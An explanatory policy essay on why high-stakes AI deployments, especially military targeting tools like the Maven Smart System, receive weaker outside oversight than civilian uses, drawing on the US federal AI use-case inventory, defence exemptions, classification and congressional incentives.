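# Why the highest-stakes AI deployments tend to receive the weakest oversight

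## The meaning of stakes, oversight and exemption

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is done by people who do not run an AI system but can examine it and, if necessary, make its operator change it or switch it off. Governments, hospitals, banks and armed forces all use AI, and the amount of outside scrutiny they receive varies widely. In several important areas, the most dangerous uses seem to receive the least. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks, in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, calls it a paradox that national security decisions are among the most important a government makes and often the least open to view. Testing the claim that higher stakes bring weaker oversight requires fixed meanings for "stakes" and "oversight", which writers on AI use loosely.

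### Two tools

A triage tool in a hospital emergency department uses patients' symptoms and vital signs to propose who should see a doctor first. In the European Union, outsiders' power to examine these tools is set to come largely from product regulation. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, the obligations for high-risk systems include independent conformity assessment (a check that the product meets the law's requirements), risk management and registration. The assessment can expose a tool's faults, and a vendor may not sell a tool that fails it.

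These duties are not yet in force. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules for Annex III systems begin to apply on 2 December 2027. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the delay to the wish to have technical standards ready for companies first. Until then, medical device regulators, courts that hear negligence claims, and patients who complain remain the outside checks on a triage tool.

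The closest public example of a classified tool that ranks targets for air strikes is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that the US Department of Defense uses in targeting. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) says US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 campaign against Iran, ten times what they could process before Maven. More than 100,000 personnel use the system, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

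No outside regulator has to approve such a tool before forces use it. The outsiders who might examine it are mainly congressional committees, courts and inspectors general, with whistleblowers as a last resort. Deeks's Just Security essay describes Congress as short of staff and expertise in this area, and the courts as largely deferring to the executive. Even elected overseers can struggle to get the facts. On 28 February 2026 a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and in mid-July members of Congress were still demanding the findings of the Department's own investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Just Security noted that summer that nobody had publicly attributed the strike to an AI error, but without the findings outsiders can't confirm one or rule it out. Congress could stop the tool by passing a law or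 refusing money, but either would take a majority that knows what it is voting on.

### Stakes

The stakes of a deployment are how severe, widespread and irreversible its harm could be. The two tools are close in severity, since a wrong answer from either can kill. They differ more in reversibility, because a patient whom the triage tool places too low in the queue is often still in the building, where a nurse can reassess them and move them up, while a missile strike cannot be undone. A tool that feeds a thousand strikes in a day can repeat one fault, such as an outdated record of what a building is for, many times before anyone has investigated the first mistake. A triage tool used in hundreds of hospitals can also repeat a fault, so the two differ in scale only by degree.

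Stakes depend on the deployment rather than the model. Some people use Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to tidy up their emails. Just Security cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief AI officer that a government version of Grok contributed to workflows in Maven during the Iran war, in which US forces used over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

The probability of an error is separate from its stakes. Just Security reports that in early testing, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. A better model would make errors less likely, but it would not reduce the harm to people at a wrongly chosen target.

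Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose one system has a one-in-ten chance each year of killing ten people, and another has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of killing 100,000. Expected deaths are one a year for both (0.1 × 10 and 0.00001 × 100,000), but the second system could kill 10,000 times as many people.

It seems more sensible to let stakes determine how strong a reviewer's powers are, and probability guide where the reviewer spends time, than to base oversight on expected harm. An economist might disagree, because a rule based only on stakes would send inspectors after remote disasters while common accidents continued. That argument has force where someone trustworthy knows the probability, but for a classified or unreleased system the estimate usually comes from the operator, and checking it is one of the purposes of oversight. Expected harm also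 depends on the oversight itself. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges the effectiveness of human oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Effective oversight therefore lowers expected harm, which would make a closely reviewed system look as though it needed little review.

Reversibility also affects when review has to happen. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that after-the-fact supervision no longer manages risk once AI systems act on their own. When the harm is irreversible, much the same is true of a tool that only advises.

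### The four parts of oversight

Oversight is review by someone who is independent of the operator and has access to the facts, the expertise to understand and judge them, and the power to force a change.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes up a similar proposal, that a person overseeing an AI system is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access (knowledge of what the system is doing), self-control and fitting intentions. These conditions do not include independence. Fitting intentions are the closest, but intentions are hard to inspect, whereas anyone can look up who appoints a reviewer and who can dismiss one.

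Access means a right to see the system, its records and its failures, beyond what the operator chooses to show. The operator of an AI system may not have all the facts about it. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which developers know how their models tend to fail, customers know how they will use them, and neither group has the other's knowledge, partly because companies treat it as confidential. A reviewer with full access to the Department of Defense might therefore lack the test results that xAI holds on Grok.

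Reviewers need expertise to turn access into findings. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that auditing a system's logs helps only if the auditor can recognise from them what went wrong. This is harder with statistical AI than with ordinary software. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional human rights commission in September 2026 that small changes in such a system's inputs can produce very different outputs (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In the more complex systems, investigators may be unable to reconstruct how a recommendation came about. A reviewer of a targeting tool needs to understand these problems as well as targeting and the law of war.

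Whether an overseer is independent depends on where one draws the boundary of the operator. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. Managers can describe the inspector as overseeing the line or as part of it, and the work is the same either way. The same ambiguity applies to the Department of Defense's Inspector General, who audits and investigates the Department from within. The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General* places this official under the Secretary of Defense's direction and control for any audit that needs information on sensitive operational plans or intelligence matters. The Secretary may forbid the audit, withhold the information or block a subpoena after determining that national security requires it. The Inspector General must then inform several congressional committees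 within 30 days, and the Secretary has another 30 days to send them reasons.

An audit of how a target-ranking tool performed in a live campaign would almost certainly involve operational plans. The Inspector General is therefore fairly independent when investigating overcharging by a contractor, but much less so when auditing the targeting tool. The notice to Congress makes it difficult for the Secretary to stop an audit secretly, but the committees would not learn what the audit would have found.

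Power to compel covers both obtaining evidence and deciding outcomes. The U.S. Code lets the Inspector General subpoena witnesses, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena, but the office must use other procedures for federal employees. An inspector general can only recommend that the Department suspend a tool, and the Secretary decides whether to do it.

Strength in one part of oversight does not make up for weakness in another. Reviewers who lack authority can only watch, even if they can see every file. If they have authority but no access to the files, they will mostly approve what they receive.

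### Approval, compliance and transparency

Armed forces often answer worries about AI by pointing to the human who makes the final decision. The Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. At the September hearing, as Oliverio reports, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn objected that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", since the person pressing it may lack the information, the time or the ability to challenge the recommendation. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average. Many teams work in parallel, so this average does not measure how long any one officer had, but it is a reason to ask. Manheim and Homewood warn that a person who merely signs off on a computed decision provides a "veneer" of human oversight.

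The officer is part of the operation, so even a careful one with plenty of time is not an overseer in the sense used here. Manheim and Homewood would call the officer's work control, which is meant to prevent failures before or during operation, whereas oversight reviews operations afterwards or sets policy from above. Control may well save more lives on a given night, because no outside body can review a strike in the minutes before it happens. But an outside body can find out whether officers actually exercise control, for example by checking how often they reject recommendations.

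Internal compliance is closer to oversight. Gaube and colleagues use the word "oversight" for several layers of work. In their hospital example, these include a radiologist who corrects one report, a designer who watches for declining accuracy and a compliance officer who can order retraining. People inside an organisation usually have better access than any outsider, and often more expertise, but the organisation's head can overrule them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the autonomous weapons directive to mission planning and target selection. That would widen the Department's own rules considerably, but it would add oversight only so far as someone outside the Department could check whether officials follow them.

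Transparency is disclosure of information to the public, and it and oversight can each exist without the other. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, for example, provides oversight with very little transparency. It hears government requests for national security surveillance behind closed doors, usually with only the government's lawyers present, and the public sees few of its rulings. Its members are federal judges who read classified material and can refuse a request, and the intelligence agencies cannot dismiss them. The court's weak point is access to information, because the judges depend heavily on what the government tells them.

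When an AI company publishes a safety report with a new frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, anyone may read the report, and an expert may spot a badly designed test. If no law or contract lets that expert demand the underlying data or delay the release, the report provides transparency without oversight. Publicity can still embarrass the company into changing course, but the company decides whether to do so. Independent investigators of military AI face a similar limit. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early military AI in Somalia reduced harm. Such a finding can inform the public and Congress, but it does not oblige the Department to open its files or respond.

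### Proportionate oversight

Oversight is proportionate when each of its four parts grows with the stakes. The table roughly describes the two ends of the scale.

| Part | Low stakes: a tool that sorts office mail | High stakes: a tool that ranks strike targets |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the facts | A summary from the operator on request | Direct entry to the system, its logs and its incident files, classified or not, and to the supplier's test results |
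| Expertise | A general auditor | Specialists in the type of model and in targeting, with time to run their own tests |
| Independence | An outside firm that the operator hires | A body whose staff and budget the operator does not control |
| Power to compel | Recommendations that the operator must answer | Authority to demand evidence and to suspend use |

The table omits publicity because a classified tool could meet every entry in the right-hand column without the public learning that it exists. The targeting tool could receive more of every kind of oversight than the mail sorter and still have much less than its stakes call for.

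Oversight can also do more harm when the stakes are higher. A leaked target list may get people killed, and so may a review that delays a strike on a missile launcher. The definition of proportionality used here measures how far an arrangement falls short. It does not settle whether a government should accept those risks, and the operator can argue that the shortfall is justified.

High-stakes AI systems fall below the standard for oversight mainly because of exemptions, classification, emergencies and company secrecy. An exemption takes a class of uses out of a rule that would otherwise cover them, as when a law on high-risk AI leaves out military systems. Classification restricts information about a system to people with a security clearance, which excludes most of those with the expertise to assess it. In an emergency, declaring or invoking a crisis or a war gives a government extra powers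 or suspends rules that would otherwise apply. Company secrecy keeps a developer's unreleased models, test results and internal uses of AI from outsiders on commercial or security grounds, often when no state secret is involved.

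## Whether oversight really falls as the stakes rise

Exemptions, classification and company secrecy can explain weak oversight of the most dangerous AI only if that oversight is weak. Some people who say it is weak mean that oversight always falls as the stakes rise. Others mean that it rises with the stakes until a use enters a secret or exempt domain, such as military targeting, and then drops. A sceptic might reject both claims and argue that classified uses get plenty of review in secret, so the domains differ only in what outsiders can see.

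Oversight sometimes rises with the stakes. Regulators must approve an airliner or a new medicine before the public can use it, but they don't require this for office chairs. European law treats a hospital triage tool as high-risk and places few requirements on a mail sorter. The dispute is whether oversight drops at the boundary or only becomes harder to see there. The US government's inventory of its own AI is a good place to start because it covers thousands of uses and sorts them by impact.

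### The federal inventory

US agencies report their uses of AI each year to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). For 2025 they listed 3,611 uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The total includes pilots, systems still in development and some retired ones. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not take part. Other agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system, which is a government information system used for intelligence, military command, weapons or related missions.

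Agencies labelled 445 of these uses, or 12.3%, as high-impact. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the memo that created the category, applies the label when an agency uses the AI's output as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. The agency must then test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and, where appropriate, let those affected appeal. An agency that had not met these duties by 3 April 2026 was supposed to stop using the system. On paper, then, civilian government requires stronger safeguards when the stakes are higher.

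Most of these safeguards are internal compliance rather than oversight. The impact assessment needs an independent reviewer, but OMB asks only for someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system. Langevin (2026) notes in *Who Governs Government AI?* that the 2024 rules gave this job to the agency's chief AI officer or an advisory board, neither of which was really outside the agency. Outside oversight comes from OMB, which receives a report of every waiver within 30 days and can ask an agency why it decided that a use was not high-impact, and from the public, who can read the list.

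Compliance has been patchy. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about risk. That count includes safeguards that agencies described as in progress, so some gaps are less serious than they sound. A more serious case is Mobile Fortify, a phone app that immigration agents use to check faces and fingerprints against agency records. Agents began using it in May 2025, but FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* reported that by the following January, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had still not finished an impact assessment, set up an appeal process or established a fail-safe.

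The high-impact label also matches the stakes only loosely. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, which makes sense for an agency that runs hospitals, but its list includes a voice bot for call centres. The Department of Homeland Security decided that a Palantir tool called ELITE, which ICE officers use to extract information from records such as warrants, was not high-impact. The Department reasoned that the tool only produces tidied-up address data, but a wrong address could still send officers to the wrong home.

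### The "principal basis" test

OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including medical diagnosis and identifying criminal suspects. An agency can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing why its use does not meet the definition. Agencies did so for 110 uses in 2025, and AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) confirms that these are not among the 445. In January 2026, Homeland Security listed 46 uses for which it had rebutted the presumption and 51 that it accepted as high-impact.

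Many agencies argued that the AI's output was not the principal basis for any decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, called the definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, made a more basic objection. High-impact AI usually informs a person who then decides, so it can be very hard to say whether the AI was the principal basis. Friedler thinks it is much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision at all. But that test would also cover ordinary search tools, and officials would spend months writing impact assessments for software that nobody considers dangerous.

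Agencies apply the high-impact test inconsistently. Brookings found that ICE rejected the high-impact label whenever the output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection kept the label for uses whose output was not the sole basis. Two Department of Justice offices appear to have listed the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, one as high-impact and the other as not.

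The change of administration does not explain all of this. Langevin finds "principal basis" in the definitions of both the 2024 and the 2025 memos, although Brookings treats it as a Trump administration standard that replaced the broader "control or significantly influence". Just Security says Homeland Security was already applying the phrase narrowly under the 2024 memo, though "a principal basis" need only mean an important factor. Brookings' own comparison of uses across the two years also suggests continuity. Of the uses that agencies had flagged in 2024 and that Wirtschafter could find again in 2025, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, including tools that help FBI field offices triage threats.

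### Changed reporting rules

The inventory grew by 69% in a year by Brookings' count and by 105% by Government Executive's, which starts from a lower 2024 total. Both figures exaggerate the growth in actual use. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had not changed its use of AI much and had started to report research and development uses. NASA accounted for more than a quarter of the increase that Brookings measured.

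Reporting rules can also shorten the inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* lets agencies report 20 common uses, such as drafting documents or generating code, collectively if they are not high-impact. So an office where everyone writes with a chatbot may add only one line to the inventory.

NASA's hundreds of research projects, only one of which is high-impact, also lower the high-impact share for the whole government. The 2024 share is uncertain. Brookings puts it at 16.5%, while *AI in Action*, a summary by the federal Chief Information Officers Council, gives about 13%, probably from an earlier tally.

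| Way of counting | High-impact uses | Share of all uses |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, as published | 445 of 3,611 | 12.3% |
| 2025, without NASA | 444 of 3,186 | 13.9% |
| 2025, adding the 110 rebutted uses | 555 of 3,611 | 15.4% |
| 2024, Brookings | 351 of about 2,130 | 16.5% |
| 2024, CIO Council | not given | about 13% |

The share of government AI under the stricter rules fell by a quarter or rose slightly, depending on which rows one compares, so the trend is too unreliable to support strong conclusions. The 12.3% is best read as the share of disclosed civilian uses that agencies themselves accept as high-impact.

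### The 378 defence uses

Department of Defense officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, that the Department had reported 378 AI uses as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). Taken at face value, that figure would put the Department about level with Veterans Affairs, which reported 367 uses, and behind NASA. This is hard to believe, given that the Department wants to become an "AI first" fighting force.

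Part of the problem is the unit of counting, since one use may be a trial with a dozen participants or a system as widely used as Maven. Older figures don't help. An earlier GAO report, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, gives 685 defence AI projects as of April 2021. That number excluded classified projects and those funded from the Department's operations and maintenance budget, because the budget documents for both were not machine-readable. It seems very unlikely that the Department nearly halved its use of AI over the next five years. The 2026 count is of uses rather than projects, and one project can serve several uses or none.

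Outsiders also cannot sort the 378 uses by stakes, because the Department does not have to publish a list. Some are presumably routine, since the exemption from the inventory covers the whole Department, including any software that helps with payroll. OMB's minimum safeguards still apply to the Department's high-impact AI outside national security systems. For that AI, the sceptic is right, at least about the rules, which are the same as in a civilian agency except that no public list is required.

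The two counts therefore show a large difference in transparency. The public can read about thousands of civilian uses individually, but gets little more than a total for defence. The counts can't show which side has more dangerous AI, or which side reviews it better.

### What happens at the boundary

OMB's rules are better evidence than its numbers. Its list of presumed high-impact uses includes "kinetic or non-kinetic measures for attack or active defense" that could cause significant injury. A tool that ranks strike targets seems to belong on that list, but the memo does not cover AI in national security systems, where the government would run such a tool. OMB evidently did not think the stakes were too low for the memo to cover, since it listed attacks alongside medical diagnosis.

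OMB states that other policies still apply to exempt systems, including the Department's strategy for responsible AI and its autonomous weapons directive. But defence and intelligence officials wrote these policies for their own organisations. The policies do not replace the reports to OMB, the public list or the appeals that come with a high-impact label in a civilian agency.

The size of the gap has changed over time. From October 2024 the national security agencies had a tiered system under the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It prohibited some uses and required minimum safeguards, including risk assessments before deployment, for those it classed as high-impact. It gave nobody a right to sue, but it made safeguards rise with the stakes inside the secret domain. In June 2026 President Trump rescinded the memorandum behind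 it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says that the old policy "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates" and that the new one requires an annual review of key guidance. According to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, the replacement contains no comparable framework.

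The classified programmes were just as secret in May 2026 as in July, so secrecy did not force the government to drop graded safeguards. A later president could restore them without declassifying anything.

### Counterexamples

Nuclear weapons are as secret and as dangerous as anything a government owns, and they receive more scrutiny than most conventional arms. The operator runs some of the controls, such as coded locks and a rule that no one may handle a weapon alone, but outsiders have also had a role. An independent federal board reviews safety at the plants that build and maintain American warheads, and for years Russian inspectors counted American missiles at their bases under arms control treaties. This is the best evidence that outside review can survive in a secret domain. That review has a large gap, however, because no outside body has to approve a president's order to launch.

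Legal review of weapons also becomes more demanding as stakes rise. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would break international law, and the United States, which has not ratified it, reviews new weapons under its own policy. Lower-stakes systems such as mail sorters get no such review. But the reviewers are usually government lawyers, and few governments publish the conclusions, so the process is closer to internal compliance than to oversight. Lawyers also disagree about whether software that recommends targets but does not strike them counts as a weapon or a means of warfare.

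Some AI laws reverse the supposed pattern by placing extra duties only on the largest developers. The EU AI Act does this for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and California's frontier AI law reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither set of duties applies to a start-up with a small model. But computing power and revenue are crude measures of stakes, which depend on how a model is deployed. The EU law also exempts military and national security uses, so a model that receives extra scrutiny as a commercial product can lose much of it when an army uses it.

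The US government may have tightened and loosened AI oversight at the same time. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) reads the June 2026 memorandum and an executive order from the same week as a turn towards caution, after a period when technology firms faced fairly few restrictions. EPIC reads the same memorandum as a removal of guardrails. Both may be right if the administration was becoming stricter with developers and more permissive with its own agencies.

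These cases disprove the claim that oversight always falls as stakes rise. They are weaker evidence against the claim that oversight drops at the boundary, because laws on frontier models mostly increase oversight in the open and weapons review is mostly internal. Nuclear weapons are the real exception, and they show that the drop, though common, is not inevitable.

### The measurement problem

All of this evidence comes from public documents, and oversight of secret programmes is often secret too. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain system has effective oversight, then searches the public record and finds no sign of it. Let *t* be the chance that effective oversight would have left a public trace, and assume that ineffective oversight leaves none. The probability that the system has effective oversight is then (1 − *t*)/(2 − *t*). For a civilian agency *t* might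 be 0.9, and the probability falls from 50% to about 9%. For a classified programme *t* might be 0.2, and it falls only to about 44%. These values of *t* are invented, but with any similar values, an empty public record is much stronger evidence against effective oversight at a civilian agency than in a classified programme.

Some oversight happens in secret. In February 2022 GAO issued a sensitive report on the Department of Defense's AI strategy and AI inventory. The public version, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), came out the next month without the information the Department considered sensitive. Few outsiders would have known about the audit if GAO had not published this version. More recently, nine of the ten defence components in a GAO survey had set up oversight bodies or taken steps towards them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), although these bodies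 are part of the Department.

The problem also exists in civilian government, in a milder form. Friedler noticed that Veterans Affairs had described its safeguards in more detail in 2024 than in 2025. She told FedScoop that the agency may be taking just as much care and publishing less about it, but that the missing detail gave her "a lot less confidence". FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reported that in July 2026 Homeland Security removed the high-impact label from a tool for checking travellers' identities and deleted the risk information it had earlier published. The public can no longer tell whether the tool's safeguards are still in place.

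Public information about secret programmes is a biased sample. Leaks and inquiries tend to follow failures, which makes secret oversight look worse than it is, while agencies that choose what to release will make it look better. Governments can reduce this uncertainty without exposing the programmes. For civilian AI, OMB already requires an agency that keeps uses off the public list to publish how many of them have a waiver and how many safeguards it has waived for each. The same method could be applied to non-civilian uses.

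Formal powers are easier to observe than day-to-day review, because governments usually publish the laws that create them even when they classify the programmes. It is public, for example, that the Secretary of Defense may block certain audits by the Department's own Inspector General, and that OMB's memo does not cover national security systems. These differences are real rather than an illusion created by secrecy, so the sceptic is wrong about independence and the power to compel, two of the four parts of oversight. The sceptic could still be right about access and expertise, because a cleared reviewer working inside an intelligence agency might well see and understand more than OMB learns about a hospital's software.

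The claim holds only in a weaker form, at the boundary between civilian government and national security systems. In civilian government, safeguards rise loosely with the stakes, but they already weaken in immigration and law enforcement, where agencies have used the "principal basis" test to take sensitive tools out of the stricter category. Outsiders' formal powers drop further when a use enters a national security system. Classified review makes up for some of that loss, but nobody outside can say how much. This conclusion would be wrong if a classified body had its own budget and the authority to suspend a targeting tool, but such a body would normally need a statute, and Congress has published none that creates one.

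## Why secrecy and competition weaken oversight

Outsiders lose formal powers over an AI system when it enters national security use. A common explanation predates AI. Legislators learn about problems mostly from people who complain, and secrecy keeps outsiders from finding out what there is to complain about. Legislators who investigate secret programmes on their own initiative also win few votes for it. Military rivalry rewards speed, while much of the harm from mistakes falls on other people. AI models whose workings nobody can fully explain are also hard to review, even for someone who has the files.

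The claims about complaints, secrecy and votes depend on one another. If a legislature routinely inspected agencies itself, it would lose little if the complaints stopped. Rivalry and opaque models would make oversight harder either way.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for Congress to oversee agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, members look for misconduct themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing agencies in the field and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, others watch the agencies, and members respond when someone complains. Congress makes this possible by giving citizens and interest groups access to information, standing to challenge decisions in court and help with organising, according to Magazinnik's MIT lecture slides, *Introduction to the American Political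 Process*.

Legislators have good reasons to prefer fire alarms. McCubbins explains in *Abdication or Delegation?* that fire alarms save time and that a complaint shows a problem matters to constituents. A patrol may find problems that no voter cares about, whereas a legislator who fixes a problem constituents have complained about can claim the credit.

McCubbins and Schwartz were defending Congress against scholars who had accused its members of neglecting oversight. They argued that members had found a way to do it with less effort, by relying on outsiders to report problems. The argument about secrecy applies their description to cases where those outsiders can't see anything.

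Congress may patrol more than the theory suggests. Selin's *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) finds that it oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* finds that congressional oversight significantly affects how agencies behave. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) agree that committees spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies, but add that they often do so in response to groups that an agency has upset, rather than on patrol. Legislators probably both patrol and respond to complaints, with complaints determining much of where they look.

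A complaint does not guarantee a remedy. McCubbins points out that overturning an agency's decision normally takes both chambers and the president, so an agency can protect a policy by pleasing one of the three. To stop the use of a targeting tool that the president wanted to keep, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber or would have to refuse to fund it.

### Complaints about secret programmes

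The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires US agencies to announce new rules in advance, invite comments and explain their decisions using the evidence. McCubbins argues that these steps let interested people follow what an agency is doing and call on Congress at any point. The Act exempts military and foreign affairs functions from these steps.

If a hospital triage tool has a fault, nurses, patients, malpractice lawyers or rival vendors may notice and say so. A family whose house a missile hits will probably never learn whether software ranked it as a target, and an analyst who knows could go to prison for telling a journalist. Suing is also difficult because the state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence from a trial on security grounds. *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) notes that the privilege can shield failures that would otherwise lead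 to exposure and liability. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told a House committee in 2026 that even when a federal court finds breaches of surveillance law, the executive can stop it from making them public. Cato has been in court since October 2024 seeking records of such breaches by the FBI.

Secrecy is rarely complete. Deeks, in her Just Security essay, lists foreign allies, state and local governments and technology companies among those who sometimes see parts of classified work. Congress can also require disclosure. In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, Patel (2025) notes that Congress made the executive consider declassifying important opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The published versions, though partly blacked out, showed how some surveillance programmes worked and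 whether the agencies had obeyed the rules. Patel infers that the government could reveal more about national security AI than people commonly assume. If so, outsiders' lack of information is partly the result of policy, which Congress could change without requiring the government to declassify everything.

*When Should State Secrets Stay Secret?* (2015) argues that stronger oversight mechanisms have increased secrecy. One plausible reason is that legislators who are allowed to read secret files must also keep quiet about them, so people who might have complained still don't learn what the files contain.

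### Few votes in secret oversight

Legislators could make up for the missing complaints by monitoring secret programmes themselves. Zegart, in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, interviewed more than eighty intelligence officials, legislators and staff in the decade after the September 2001 attacks to find out why this works so poorly. Much of the reason is electoral. Voters pay little attention to intelligence, its interest groups are weak, and the people who care about it are spread across the country. Iowa's senators learn about farming because Iowa's farmers reward them for it, but no state has a similar bloc of voters who care about intelligence. Members also can't tell their constituents much about their intelligence work.

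In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, including the secret ones, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. The House also limited Intelligence Committee members to four terms, which gave them little time to learn the subject. Only 5% served for ten years or more, compared with 32% on the House Armed Services Committee. One staffer estimated that fewer than half of the Intelligence Committee's members came in to read the classified material.

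Secrecy also makes it easier for agencies to play one committee off against another. In 2004 Senator John D. Rockefeller IV revealed that the Senate Intelligence Committee had voted twice, with support from both parties, to end a classified satellite programme, and that the Appropriations Committee had overruled it both times. Press reports put the programme's cost at $9.5 billion, up from $5 billion, for satellites that could take pictures only in daylight and clear weather. If this had been an open defence programme, a senator who disliked the spending could have objected on the Senate floor in front of lobbyists and journalists.

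Anderson (2011), in a review of Zegart's *Eyes on Spies*, adds that secret oversight brings members little credit but plenty of blame. They can't tell anyone about the good questions they ask in closed sessions, but they share responsibility when a programme they heard about and did not object to becomes a scandal. Anderson concludes that members are better off not knowing.

Zegart's figures are old, and the number of hearings measures activity rather than quality. The figures also describe intelligence agencies better than armed forces. A third or more of the members of the armed services committees, which oversee the Department of Defense, typically had military experience, and contractors lobby openly for aircraft. Congress therefore probably pays more attention to Maven than it would to a similar tool at the CIA.

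The best evidence against the electoral explanation comes from covert action. *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress* uses the Congressional Record, statistical models and cases such as Chile and Angola to study secret US attempts to change foreign governments during the Cold War. It finds that congressional attention made these operations politically harder and operationally riskier, and significantly constrained presidents, regardless of the formal rules or party disputes of the time. Members of Congress evidently do act without an obvious electoral reward. But the paper also finds that this attention arose mainly from fights over abuses of executive power, which can't start until Congress learns of the abuses.

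Zegart attributes only part of the problem to secrecy. She doubts that oversight would improve much even if the executive told Congress everything at once, because members would still lack the expertise to ask good questions and the control over budgets to punish bad answers.

### An illustration with numbers

A simple calculation, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how these incentives can prevent oversight even when the stakes are high. Suppose an overseer inspects a programme only if the chance of finding a fault, multiplied by the credit for finding it, exceeds the cost of the inspection. That credit equals the stakes multiplied by the share of the credit that the overseer can claim in public.

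| Programme | Chance of finding a fault | Share of credit | Stakes | Expected credit | Cost | Inspects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.3 | 1 | 100 | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| Secret | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 20 | 40 | No |
| Secret, but with tips from outsiders | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 60 | 40 | Yes |
| Secret, but with full public credit | 0.1 | 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | Yes |

The overseer does not inspect the secret programme, although its stakes are ten times as high. Without tips, the overseer does not know where to look, clearances and secure rooms double the cost, and the overseer can claim only a fifth of the credit in public. If the stakes also measure what finding a fault is worth to the public, the overseer is skipping the more valuable inspection. Inspecting the secret programme would bring an expected benefit of 100 for a cost of 40, a net gain of 60, compared with 10 for the open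 inspection.

With these numbers, either tips or credit would be enough to change the decision, but blame could change it back. If an overseer who receives tips also expects 25 points of blame for having known about the programme, the 60 falls to 35, which is less than the cost.

In this calculation, secrecy raises the level of danger at which inspection becomes worthwhile, but oversight does not always fall as stakes rise. At stakes above 2,000, the overseer would inspect the secret programme even without tips, because the expected credit would exceed 40. Some legislators also inspect from conviction, which the calculation leaves out.

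### Speed and the costs of error

The argument so far would apply to any secret programme. Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, identifies three features that make AI riskier in military use than in civilian use: competition rewards early adoption, other people suffer when the systems fail, and secrecy hides how well the systems perform.

Hospitals have been slow to adopt AI partly because a doctor who relies on an unproven tool may be liable if it harms a patient. Military commanders worry more that an enemy will adopt the tool first. The Department of Defense's 2026 AI strategy explicitly describes AI adoption as a race in which "speed wins".

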